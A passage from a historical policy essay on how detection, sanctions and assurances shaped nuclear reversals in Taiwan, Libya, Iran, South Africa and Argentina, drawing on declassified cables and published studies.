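Wu had stopped one plan, but supporters of a bomb kept looking for equipment to buy. In 1969 Canada sold INER a 40-megawatt research reactor of the type that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Known as the Taiwan Research Reactor, it began running in April 1973. The embassy noted that the military treated the reactor as a secret and that, oddly for a research reactor, it had no research program.

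Taiwan still needed a reprocessing plant. INER was building a laboratory-scale one, the "hot lab," but it was far too small to supply a weapon. In 1969 the Nixon administration had vetoed the purchase of an American reprocessing facility, so Taiwan looked for one in Europe.

Some months after Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, the State Department asked the CIA what Taiwan might do if it came to doubt American protection. Burr (2007) published the CIA's answer in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. The analysts thought Taiwan meant "to develop the capability to fabricate and test a nuclear device." The Canadian reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but they thought Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. They doubted that Taiwan would go on to test a device or stockpile untested ones, because a bomb might provoke China instead of deterring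 it and would alienate Japan and the United States.

That same November, a science counselor at the West German embassy in Washington mentioned that Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with a German firm. The United States protested in both Bonn and Taipei. Taiwan had lost its seat in the United Nations in 1971 and its IAEA membership with it, and the agency still inspected there only under a three-way agreement with the United States. The United States argued, among other things, that a reprocessing plant would need constant, conspicuous inspection, which might force the IAEA to give in to Beijing and leave Taiwan altogether. By February 7, 1973, the German firm had backed out under pressure from its own foreign ministry. The next day Taiwan's foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, said that his government had decided not to buy the plant, but Taiwan gave up nothing by this decision because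 the seller had already withdrawn.

On October 12 the Americans learned that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies. Richard Sneider, who later argued for bluntness as ambassador in Seoul, had already proposed sending a study team to Taiwan, and it went in November. Its members told Shen they had picked up hints that some officials saw reprocessing as a way to keep a military option open, and warned that American nuclear cooperation was at risk. Shen replied that the government had "definitely dropped" the idea. William Gleysteen, a diplomat on the team, would not guarantee that this would last. He advised Washington to go directly to Premier Chiang Ching-kuo if anything suspicious turned up.

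### 1976: a pledge not to reprocess

By July 1976, American embassies in Europe had reported that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant. Around the same time, Rudolph Rometsch, the head of safeguards at the IAEA, inspected the reactor and nearby buildings and found signs of secret reprocessing work at INER. He then told a *Washington Post* reporter only that a pilot plant in Taiwan could eventually be used for reprocessing, but at the end of August the newspaper ran the story under the headline "Taiwan Seen Reprocessing Nuclear Fuel."

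The State Department believed it had "conclusive evidence" that INER was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology. In September Ambassador Leonard Unger demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. The government replied in a note that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing." Unger also met Chiang, who first tried to obscure the issue, then promised to discontinue the pilot plant. A few days later Chiang's cabinet publicly declared that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons.

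The State Department had told Unger not to express satisfaction with any of this, to keep the matter open. When he told Chiang in October that the United States would keep watching, Chiang offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and "work anywhere in the nuclear field." Unger preferred occasional visits by expert teams, and these became the main way the United States checked on INER.

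### 1977: the demand to change INER's work

The first of these teams came in January 1977. Shortly before it arrived, the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing, less than four months after Chiang's pledge. Deputy Foreign Minister Frederick Chien seemed "bewildered" when Unger asked him about it. When the visiting experts explained to INER's leaders how restrictive American policy had become, the leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes."

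Oksenberg (1977), in *U.S. Nuclear Team’s Findings re ROC*, told the White House that the team had concluded Taiwan would be able to detonate a device in two to four years unless the United States acted. An early draft of the team’s findings recommended ending all research that involved material usable in weapons. Then, in March, a visitor who was probably an IAEA inspector told an American official in Tokyo about an exit port in the reactor’s used-fuel pond. The IAEA’s safeguards did not cover this port, so someone could have taken fuel rods out through it unseen. Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, writes that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide the port. Inspectors had not found any fuel missing.

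On March 26 the State Department sent Unger a script to deliver to Chiang. Unger was to tell him that much of INER's work had far more to do with a nuclear explosive than with electricity. Taiwan must suspend the reactor, hand its plutonium to the United States, and end all work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water. It must also redirect its researchers toward nuclear power and avoid anything the United States judged useful for a bomb. The department also drafted the reply it wanted from Chiang.

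Taiwan accepted almost all of it on April 12. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode mentions one minor exception, about telling the IAEA that the reactor had stopped. INER closed the hot lab and ended the Dutch deal. It told its staff that the reactor was down for routine maintenance, and only a few officials knew the truth. Unger thought the leadership was making "an honest, albeit reluctant, effort to comply," but he was hearing of discontent among the nuclear scientists.

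The United States let the reactor restart on conditions set out that December in the State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977). IAEA inspectors would measure the used fuel, watch workers move it to dry storage and seal each storage place. Taiwan would later ship the fuel to a site the United States chose. If practicable, INER would convert the reactor to low-enriched uranium, making it a poorer source of bomb plutonium. The Americans would keep "unlimited access" to every nuclear facility.

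### 1978: lasers and another pledge

An American team returned in the summer of 1978 and went to the Chungshan Institute, whose director had not wanted the visit and disagreed with his government's policy against weapons work. The experts found signs of research there on enriching uranium with lasers, and they could not rule out similar work elsewhere.

Burr, working only from censored cables in 2007, wrote that the institute might have been running a secret enrichment program. The letter that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent to Chiang in September 1978, declassified in 2015, is milder. In the State Department's *Follow-Up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), Vance told Chiang that the rules on laser work might have been unclear, and that the administration did not think Taiwan had deliberately evaded the agreement. He still threatened to end American nuclear exports if such doubts arose again.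 In the same cable, the State Department complained that INER had not yet converted its plutonium metal laboratory, fifteen months after agreeing to change its work. The 1978 episode is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than those of 1976 and 1977, but it shows how closely the Americans were watching by then, since they objected to research at its earliest stage.

Chiang, by now president, was angrier than Unger had ever seen him. He said the United States should take his word and that it treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate." Within a week he nevertheless gave a broader assurance than before, writing that Taiwan was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water and had "no intention whatsoever" of developing a nuclear device. A State Department intelligence expert called the reply "highly reassuring" and found no evidence of a weapons program,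 though he thought some INER projects still needed close scrutiny.

### The reactor kept running

In January 1979 the United States recognized the government in Beijing. It ended formal relations with Taiwan and let the defense treaty expire. That month a senior Taiwanese official told a defense symposium that the country should develop nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer." Others at the symposium strongly disagreed. An American team that visited in May found INER's staff "highly cooperative" and saw no suspicious research.

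The parts of the 1977 agreement that would have made cheating harder moved slowly. American and Taiwanese engineers studied the reactor conversion for years, and in October 1980 INER belittled the American design and proposed only a partial conversion, according to the State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program*. Taiwan agreed in 1982 to send the used fuel to the United States, but the two sides had not settled who would pay for all of it. Negroponte (1986), in *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, told a colleague that by March 1986 the reactor was discharging 180 used rods a year and about 2,000 were in storage. ISCAP (2014), the panel that hears appeals over classified US documents, lists a declassified paper about assistance with the conversion from December 22, 1987, exactly ten years after the State Department sent its terms for restarting the reactor.

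Taiwan kept its source of plutonium throughout, so anyone who wanted a bomb still needed only a way to separate it. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, a powerful military leader, ordered INER to reach the point where it could produce nuclear weapons within three to six months, about as long as the military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack. Albright and Stricker found that INER's scientists ran computer simulations and tested high explosives, and that Taiwan began building a secret and fairly large reprocessing plant. Burr dates the start of construction to 1987.

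### Chang Hsien-yi

Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, one of the scientists working on the program, was reporting to the CIA. He told his story to CNN in 2025, and Cheung reported it in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. Chang joined the Chungshan Institute as an army captain and went to the United States for training, first at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. He said the students Taiwan sent there all knew they were meant to learn skills for weapons work. In 1969 or 1970, a stranger who claimed to be in the nuclear power business phoned and invited him to lunch. Chang declined, and learned only years later that the caller was from the CIA.

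He returned to Taiwan in 1977 with a doctorate and led INER's work on computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions. The CIA approached him again in 1980, while he was visiting the United States, and this time he agreed to talk. The agency gave him a lie-detector test to check that he was not a double agent. He did occasional tasks for it and became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer he knew as Mark in safehouses around Taipei, where he answered questions about new projects and confirmed or corrected what the CIA had heard elsewhere. He also photographed documents.

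These dates mean that Chang was not behind the American discoveries of the 1970s, contrary to common belief. Albright and Stricker conclude that he was not yet a spy then and that someone else probably was. The dates also mean that the CIA had a regular source inside INER about a year before Hau's order.

Chang gave CNN several reasons. He took seriously the warnings from Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, that China would respond with force if Taiwan got nuclear weapons. He regarded people on both sides of the strait as Chinese and thought it was "nonsense" to build nuclear weapons to use against them. He said the Chernobyl accident of 1986 made him more certain. In 2017 he had given Focus Taiwan a different reason, that he feared ambitious politicians would use the weapons. These reasons are compatible, but he gave them decades after the events and may have shaped them to justify himself.

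Many in Taiwan still hold it against Chang. Alexander Huang, a professor of strategic studies at Tamkang University, told CNN, "I believe he is a traitor," because nuclear weapons would have been useful in bargaining with Beijing. Other critics object that one man decided for the whole island that it was better off without a deterrent. Su Tzu-yun, of a government defense institute, thinks the loss matters less than the critics suggest, because Taiwan can now use precision missiles against a landing force. Chang says there was no betrayal, "at least not to myself." A Taiwanese warrant for his arrest expired in 2000, but he has never gone back.

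### The end in 1988

The Reagan administration decided in 1987 to close the program. Chiang Ching-kuo was dying and Taiwan was moving from martial law toward elections. According to Albright and Stricker, American officials feared that Hau would try to seize control and order the bomb built, though their fear doesn't establish that he would have.

In January 1988 the CIA took Chang, his wife and their three children out of Taiwan. According to *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (Farley, 2019), his information was so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could have traced it to him, and a trial would have embarrassed both governments. Chiang died the same month, and his successor, the reformer Lee Teng-hui, had little time to settle in before the Americans arrived with their demands.

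American officials visited INER and found what Burr describes as a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive fuel. It was apparently part of the plant Chang had told them about. They required Taiwan to dismantle it and permanently shut down the research reactor, and the administration insisted that Lee sign a new memorandum renouncing nuclear weapons research. Albright and Stricker write that it took fifty truckloads of concrete, most of the island's output that day, to make the reprocessing plant unusable. By late March the reactor had stopped, and that spring the two governments arranged to send its heavy water to the United States. The used fuel took longer to remove. Farley writes that by the end of the year the Americans no longer had significant concerns.

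Albright told CNN that Chang's evidence mattered because Taiwan could not deny it. Before then, INER had a civilian explanation ready for nearly everything, and American officials did not know how to counter its explanations.

### What the secret plant was for

Accounts of the program disagree on two important facts. Hersman and Peters wrote in 2006 that Taiwan had separated 30 kilograms of plutonium by 1978, enough for several bombs, and that it started building enrichment facilities in 1987.

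The first statement is almost certainly a mistake. Albright and Stricker identify the 1980s project as a plutonium separation plant and say where it stood. Press reports from the time agree, including the one summarized in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

The figure of 30 kilograms of plutonium cannot be right either. Burr writes that in 1988 the Taiwanese "had not yet separated any plutonium," and INER's hot lab could never have produced that much. Victor Cheng, a senior Taiwanese nuclear official, told the Americans in 1973 that the lab would make about 300 grams a year. At that rate, 30 kilograms would have taken a century. Taipei Times (1999) quotes Cheng as giving a figure of only 15 grams a year. Hersman and Peters themselves say that by 1988 Taiwan lacked enough separated material for one weapon. The 30 kilograms may refer to plutonium still inside the reactor's used fuel,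 which would fit the CIA's estimate of two bombs' worth a year.

Burr's "any" is probably slightly too strong. In 2004, diplomats told the Associated Press that IAEA samples pointed to small separation experiments until about the mid-1980s. Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council replied in Taipei Times (2004) that the experiments had ended in the late 1970s and had nothing to do with weapons. The amounts were tiny in either case.

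### An option or an arsenal?

If Taiwan never meant to build a bomb, American detection prevented less than it seems. Farley thinks Taiwan was hedging, meaning that it wanted the ability to produce a device but had no specific intention of producing one. Chiang came close to saying this in early 1977, when he claimed that Taiwan had a nuclear weapons capability but did not intend to use it to make weapons. He dropped the claim after Unger objected. Hau's order is also consistent with hedging, because it called for the capability to produce weapons quickly, not a stockpile.

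But this hedging was advanced. Albright and Stricker write that Taiwan had chosen a warhead design, with an oval core to make it small, and planned to carry the bomb to China in a fighter's modified fuel tank. According to Lo and Chung's *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, Chang gave a similar account in an oral history. American intelligence officers thought in 1988 that Taiwan was one to two years from being able to build a bomb. Once it had that ability, Taiwan could have built one during a single crisis, perhaps before Washington or Beijing could intervene.

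CIA analysts correctly predicted in 1972 that Taiwan would not test a bomb. Albright and Stricker say that the program's leaders ruled out a full-scale test early on because the island was too small and a test at sea was politically impossible, so they relied on simulations and explosives experiments instead. This makes the CIA's forecast less comforting, because any bomb Taiwan built would probably have been untested.

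Taiwan also wanted the option to build nuclear weapons, rather than the weapons themselves, partly because of the risk of discovery. According to CNN, it avoided building a stockpile to reduce the chance of exposure. The 1972 analysts had similarly doubted that Taipei would lightly endanger its ties with the United States. Wu Ta-you had also cited a possible clash with Washington when he argued against the 1967 plan.

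Wu is still the best evidence for restraint from within. He won without any American threat, after the State Department had declined to block the purchase, and cost was part of his case. But his success was brief, and INER had ordered its Canadian reactor within about two years. The security model explains why. China still had the bomb, and each American step toward Beijing gave Taiwan another reason to want its own.

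### Why earlier promises failed and the last one held

Explanations other than pressure fit Taiwan's reversal less well than South Korea's. Hayes and Moon can argue that Park gave way because the Americans showed they would stay. But the United States ended its alliance with Taiwan in 1979, and Taiwan still gave way when confronted in 1988, even though China was as threatening as before. Albright and Stricker attribute this to leverage, since Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor fuel, arms and whatever protection remained, and could not replace any of them. Burr agrees that Taiwan was dependent but adds that fear of angering Beijing may also have restrained it.

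The same leverage had not made the earlier promises last. The pledge of September 1976 had failed by January, and the pledges of 1977 and 1978 did not stop Hau in 1985. Some of this may have been deception by Chiang, and some may have come from officers and scientists who never accepted his promises, as American diplomats suspected at the time. The cables are not enough to tell which. Taiwan also faced little penalty for breaking a promise. As far as the released record shows, it lost the forbidden project each time, but the Americans never carried out their threat to cut off its fuel.

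Monitoring did not always keep Taiwan to its word. Work on a secret plant began in the 1980s, even though the Americans had had unlimited access to Taiwan's nuclear facilities since 1977 and the IAEA had cameras at the reactor. Inspectors had done well in 1976 and 1977, when they found suspicious work in buildings they could enter. But the CIA needed an insider in the 1980s because the people involved had learned what inspectors looked for.

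Continued monitoring is only one possible reason the 1988 agreement has lasted. The agreement also took away the reactor and its fuel, which earlier agreements had left in place. Taiwan became a democracy in the following decade, and the program's scientists retired or died. Albright and Stricker think it very unlikely that Taiwan will ever revive the program, and estimate that rebuilding the facilities and workforce would take several years.

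## Did Libya and Iran turn back because they were found out?

Libya gave up a secret nuclear weapons program in December 2003, and Iran halted part of its own at about the same time. Both had bought centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who ran a black-market supply network. The United States was not allied with either country, so it could not threaten to withdraw protection, as it had done with South Korea and Taiwan. It could punish them with sanctions or war and offer to end that punishment.

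### Libya in 2003

Libya had spent heavily on its program but had little to show for it. According to Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Muammar Qaddafi's government paid Khan $100 million to $200 million in late 2001 or early 2002 for a complete enrichment plant with ten thousand centrifuges. Khan also supplied a Chinese warhead design and several cylinders of uranium gas. But in 2002 Libya had only nine centrifuges connected and working, and it had tested its machines without uranium.

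In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its unconventional weapons. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, uses interviews with nine former American, British and IAEA officials to reconstruct what followed. Tobey served in the Bush administration and published the study in *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, so it reflects the winning side's recollections. No comparable Libyan account exists, and nobody knows what happened to Qaddafi's archives after his fall in 2011.

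Stephen Kappes, a senior CIA officer, and a British colleague met the Libyans in April, May and August. At the first meeting, Kusa admitted that Libya had violated almost every arms control treaty it had signed. He suggested that Libya would eliminate its secret programs, but he wanted a "sign of good faith" first and did not mention verification. In early September the two officers met Qaddafi in Tripoli. He said he wanted to "clean the file," but according to Pauly he angrily denied having the weapons. He also objected to inspections, but said "visits" by technical experts might be acceptable.

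The CIA's spies in Khan's network had meanwhile learned that centrifuge parts were on their way to Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On October 3, with German and Italian consent, the ship was brought to the Italian port of Taranto, where authorities removed five containers of parts labeled "used machine parts." On October 7, a British officer told the Libyans about the seizure. They answered that people who knew nothing about the talks had ordered the shipment before the talks started. They also agreed to a visit by American and British experts, which began on October 19.

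During that visit the Libyans discussed their missiles and chemical weapons but still concealed most of the nuclear work. On November 20 Kappes gave them a February 2002 recording of Khan talking about centrifuges with the head of Libya's nuclear program. During a second visit, from December 1 to 12, the Libyans admitted that they had a nuclear weapons program and showed the visitors the warhead design. Negotiators then argued for six hours in London over the wording of a public statement, and Prime Minister Tony Blair telephoned Qaddafi to settle his remaining doubts. Libya made its announcement on December 19.

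### What the seizure changed

The talks had been going on for more than six months when the ship reached Taranto, so the seizure cannot explain why Libya came forward, but it helps explain how much Libya eventually admitted. The talks had produced no agreement on verification until then, but the experts arrived in Libya twelve days after the British disclosed the seizure. Tobey thinks the intelligence also probably convinced the Libyans that they could not have built a bomb even if they had kept trying.

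Qaddafi had already accepted the idea of visits in September, so the seizure may only have hastened the first one. But the pattern recurred with the recording, which the Libyans received in November, before they gave a nearly full account in December. After Qaddafi's fall, the new Libyan government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared and that the American and British teams had missed. This hidden stockpile suggests that he was willing to keep weapons nobody knew about, though it does not prove what he would have done with his centrifuges.

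The Libyan excuse for the shipment may have been partly true, since Libya had paid for the plant well before March 2003. But Libya had been in secret talks with the United States on and off since 1999 and made its largest nuclear purchase during that period, so Qaddafi was evidently able to seek better relations and a bomb at the same time.

### Sanctions and the invasion of Iraq

Sanctions best explain why Qaddafi wanted a deal at all. The United Nations had imposed sanctions in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, and suspended them in 1999 when Libya handed over two suspects. American sanctions remained, and Washington told Libya that lifting them would depend on its weapons programs. By 2003 Libya was producing half as much oil as in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workers were unemployed. Kappes thought the Libyans wanted foreign investment in their decaying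 oil industry and places at Western universities. At the London meeting, they tried to discuss lifting sanctions first.

Yet Libya had revived its nuclear program in 1995, while both sets of sanctions were in force. This fits Miller's finding that sanctions mostly fail against programs already running. Sanctions made a deal attractive to Qaddafi, but he would not give up the bomb for one as long as he thought he might have both.

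Vice President Dick Cheney and others in the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq for Libya's reversal. Libya made its first approach when the United States was plainly close to attacking another Arab government over its weapons, which supports their view. Kappes also believed the Libyans were impressed by how quickly a small American force had overthrown the Taliban in Afghanistan.

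Pauly doubts that fear alone was enough to make Qaddafi give up his program. After American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986, Qaddafi said that Arabs needed the atomic bomb to defend themselves, and his program continued. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 made him suspect that the talks were a trap. When American troops captured Saddam Hussein in mid-December, Qaddafi hesitated and asked for assurances, though his experts had already disclosed almost everything. Pauly takes this hesitation as evidence that the capture nearly spoiled the deal. But fear may make a leader more eager for an agreement even as he trusts it less, so Qaddafi's hesitation does not show that fear was unimportant.

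The evidence fits a combination of these explanations. Sanctions gave Libya a lasting reason to bargain, and the approaching war probably affected when it did so. Detection determined what the bargain covered. Without its spies in Khan's network, the United States would have had little means of telling whether the nuclear part of Libya's promise was complete. Even undetected, Libya might have failed to build a bomb, since it had achieved little with the equipment it already owned.

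### Iran's halt in 2003

By about 2000 Iran had brought its weapons research together in the secret AMAD Plan, which was meant to produce five nuclear warheads. Pauly writes that its leaders had decided to acquire and test a device by 2003. In August 2002, satellite images publicly revealed that Iran was hiding an enrichment facility at Natanz and a possible heavy-water plant at Arak. The IAEA began investigating, and Iran admitted to both sites early the next year.

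In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections. Around the same time it secretly dissolved the AMAD organization and stopped building a tunnel complex intended for work on bomb cores. In a November 2007 national estimate, American intelligence agencies concluded with "high confidence" that Iran had halted its weapons design work and covert enrichment in the fall of 2003. The estimate attributed the halt primarily to international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of Iran's undeclared nuclear work.

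If the estimate was right, detection worked somewhat differently in Iran than in Taiwan or South Korea. After the public revelations about Natanz and Arak, Iran stopped its warhead work before that also became public, apparently because inspectors and foreign governments were now looking hard enough to find it.

Pauly gives more weight to the invasion of Iraq. The United States had justified that war by citing weapons programs that Iraq turned out not to have. Iran did have one, and American troops were now on its eastern and western borders. Iran continued the warhead work for months after Natanz was exposed and stopped only after the invasion, which favors Pauly's view. The two explanations are compatible, though, since exposure raised the chance of punishment and the invasion raised its likely severity.

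Iran halted only one part of its program. According to Pauly, some Iranian officials favored concessions in 2003, others wanted to race for a weapon, and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, chose a middle course. Iranian papers that Israel stole in 2018 indicate that scientists openly continued research that had civilian uses and moved other work into more deniable projects. Israel released the papers selectively and wanted to discredit the nuclear agreement then in force, but Pauly finds that IAEA documents support the same account.

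Iran also kept its route to fissile material, the hardest part of a bomb to make. It had resumed enrichment by January 2006, and in September 2009 the world learned that it had hidden another enrichment plant, at Fordow. Iran could defend enrichment as a right under the NPT, but warhead design has no innocent explanation. Iran gave up warhead design and kept enrichment, moving from an organized weapons program to hedging, much as South Korea had after 1976. This reduced the risk of punishment with fairly little loss of future options.

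### The assurance problem

A government that gets caught has a reason to yield only if it believes that yielding will end the pressure. Pauly calls this belief coercive assurance and argues that governments neglect it. By the counts Pauly cites, American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time. Pauly's explanation is that many targets believed the threat but expected to suffer whatever they did, while the usual explanation is that the threats were not frightening or believable enough.

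Whatever makes a threat more believable tends to make the promise not to carry it out if the target complies less believable. A large army near the border shows that an attack is possible, but it could also attack after the target has disarmed. A broad coalition can impose severe sanctions, but one member may refuse to lift them. If the same punishment backs several demands, meeting one of them may bring no relief. A confession can also reveal new offenses that invite new threats, which gives a guilty government a reason to keep denying everything.

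In Pauly's account, the United States and Britain dealt with each of these obstacles in Libya. They had tied Lockerbie to the UN sanctions and weapons to the American ones, so Libya could settle the two disputes separately. They kept the talks secret from Israel and from John Bolton, an American official who opposed compromise with Qaddafi. They also showed the Libyans privately what they knew. The seizure of the BBC China was therefore both a threat and a kind of reassurance, because the Libyans could admit to the centrifuges without telling their adversaries much that was new. Saif al-Islam later said that the quiet handling of the ship had convinced his father that the West was not looking for a pretext to attack. Saif had an interest in presenting the decision as a matter of trust instead of pressure, but the Libyans did become more open after each private disclosure.

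The Europeans could not offer Iran such an assurance after 2003 because the United States stayed out of their talks. Iran's IAEA representative complained that cooperation had brought "only increased pressure." When Washington joined an offer to Iran in 2006, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that "security assurances are not on the table." Iran refused the offer, even though it left open the possibility of limited enrichment. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Its economy had shrunk by 9 percent between 2012 and 2014, so the pressure clearly mattered. But the Obama administration had also separated the nuclear sanctions from those over other disputes and publicly discouraged an Israeli attack.

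President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions. They hurt Iran about as much as before, but Iran made no new concessions. Pauly considers this strong evidence for the theory, since the main thing missing was a believable promise of relief. Pauly acknowledges that the 2003 halt is evidence against it, because Iran gave up its organized weapons work while the Bush administration was offering no assurance. Severe fear can apparently produce a partial, concealed retreat without any promise, but an agreement that inspectors can verify seems to require one.

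Libya's later history made such promises harder to believe. Britain pledged in 2006 not to use force against Libya, but in 2011 British and American airpower helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi. According to Pauly, memoirs by President Obama and his advisers suggest that the 2003 bargain hardly came up when they debated the intervention. Iran still signed its own agreement in 2015, so Libya's example did not make assurance impossible.

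### When inspectors lose access

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. On June 13, Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined, and the visit never took place. As of November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

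The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But in September 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not establish the current size, composition or location of Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency had last estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, as of the day the bombing began.

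The IAEA (2025) told its board in November that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities in the months after the strikes. Another war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again. In June the United States announced that Iran would invite inspectors back, according to AFP's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026). But inspectors had still not reached the bombed sites by November 19, when *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

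The IAEA has therefore lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where material has been since inspectors last measured it. Renewed access would not fully restore that record. If inspectors found less than 440.9 kilograms, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble or Iran had moved it. Former officials told Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, that successful verification would depend on the scale and degree of access.

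Satellites and spies can make up for some of this loss, but they are better at finding buildings than at measuring uranium in a tunnel. They can miss buildings too. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski 2018) notes that American intelligence missed the early construction of a reactor in Syria. With uranium missing, outsiders could learn of an Iranian attempt to make a bomb later than they would have before the strikes, and would have less time to respond. The missing uranium is not evidence that Iran is making one.

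The strikes also made the assurance problem worse. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for the disruption of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). This argument serves Iran's interest in keeping its adversaries uncertain, and the IAEA maintains that Iran is legally obliged to grant access. But a government that expects another attack has reason to fear that fully accounting for its uranium would help its enemies choose targets. Iran has also objected to an American reward offer for information about its nuclear program, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports. Washington is seeking information from informants that inspectors can no longer provide, and Iran cites this as a reason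 to keep the inspectors out.

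## Which countries turned back without being caught?

South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Sweden are the best evidence for the demand-side schools. The United States made Taiwan stop by confronting it with proof of secret work, but no foreign government stopped any of these four that way. Outsiders still knew about some of the work. The Soviet Union found South Africa's test site twelve years before South Africa decided to give up its bombs, and Brazil's test shaft had been public knowledge for more than three years when a Brazilian president closed it.

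### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. In 1969 Prime Minister John Vorster set up a committee on "peaceful" nuclear explosives for mining, and in 1974 he turned the work toward a nuclear deterrent. Over the next two years Portugal left Angola and Mozambique, Cuban troops arrived in Angola, and Congress ended secret US support for South Africa's intervention there. The South African government had few other allies because of apartheid.

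In July 1977 two Soviet satellites photographed drilling equipment and boreholes in the Kalahari Desert. As Pauly recounts, Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter about the site on August 6, and American analysts agreed that it could only be for nuclear tests. On August 18 the American ambassador warned Foreign Minister Pik Botha of "the most serious consequences" for relations. France threatened to withhold fuel for a South African power station. Botha denied everything and demanded evidence, so the Americans showed him ten or twelve photographs. South Africa then called off its planned test and promised that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives.

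South African leaders never meant to keep that promise. They believed the American threats, but they also expected sanctions over apartheid whatever they did about the bomb. André Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy, explained, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." Detection had stopped a test, Carter's main goal, but it had not stopped the program. South Africa finished its first device by the end of 1979 and eventually had six. American intelligence suspected in the early 1980s that South Africa had built weapons but could not prove it, and the CIA apparently never learned of the building that housed them.

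Sanctions did not stop the program either. In September 1985, a cabinet committee reviewed the program while foreign lenders were calling in their loans. The committee kept the plan for an arsenal of seven weapons, dropped plans to make plutonium and would not consider signing the NPT. The next year Congress overrode President Reagan's veto of a law that combined demands about apartheid and the NPT. This made South Africa even less likely to gain anything by giving way on nuclear weapons alone.

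F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and almost immediately told a few ministers and officials that he would end apartheid and dismantle the nuclear arsenal. He approved the dismantlement plan in November. By then Cuba had agreed to withdraw from Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. White leaders expected majority rule and did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, Nelson Mandela's party. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, and he knew that this required both democracy and joining the NPT. Pauly's book is about coercion, but it attributes the final decision to political change inside South Africa rather than to any change in outsiders' actions.

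South Africa had dismantled nearly all of its nuclear weapons by the end of June 1991. It joined the NPT on July 10, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions imposed by American law the same day. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 24, 1993.

Fear of inspectors did influence how South Africa disarmed. In November 1989 its Atomic Energy Corporation advised that even three years of cleaning would not remove every trace of weapons-grade uranium from the enrichment plant. It proposed admitting the enrichment, which the IAEA would discover anyway, and concealing the weapons. The inspectors concentrated on accounting for the uranium and did not ask what it had been for. Waldo Stumpf, who had headed the corporation, recalled that the South Africans therefore never had to lie.

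Sanctions are the main reason to doubt that South Africa ended its program freely. They had made isolation expensive, and they were imposed partly because South Africa refused to sign the NPT. But both that refusal and apartheid were public. If the satellites had missed the Kalahari site, South Africa would probably have gone ahead with its test, and the pressure that De Klerk wanted to escape would have been much the same or worse. Coercion therefore helped end the program, but detection had very little to do with it.

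### Argentina's hidden enrichment plant

On November 18, 1983, Carlos Castro Madero, the retired admiral who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission, announced that his country could enrich uranium. It had done so near Pilcaniyeu, in the southwest, by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter isotope, uranium-235, crosses slightly more easily. The project had begun five years earlier. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German intelligence on India and Argentina, quotes an estimate that about a dozen Argentines knew the whole project. None of the assessments it reviews from before the announcement mentioned the plant.

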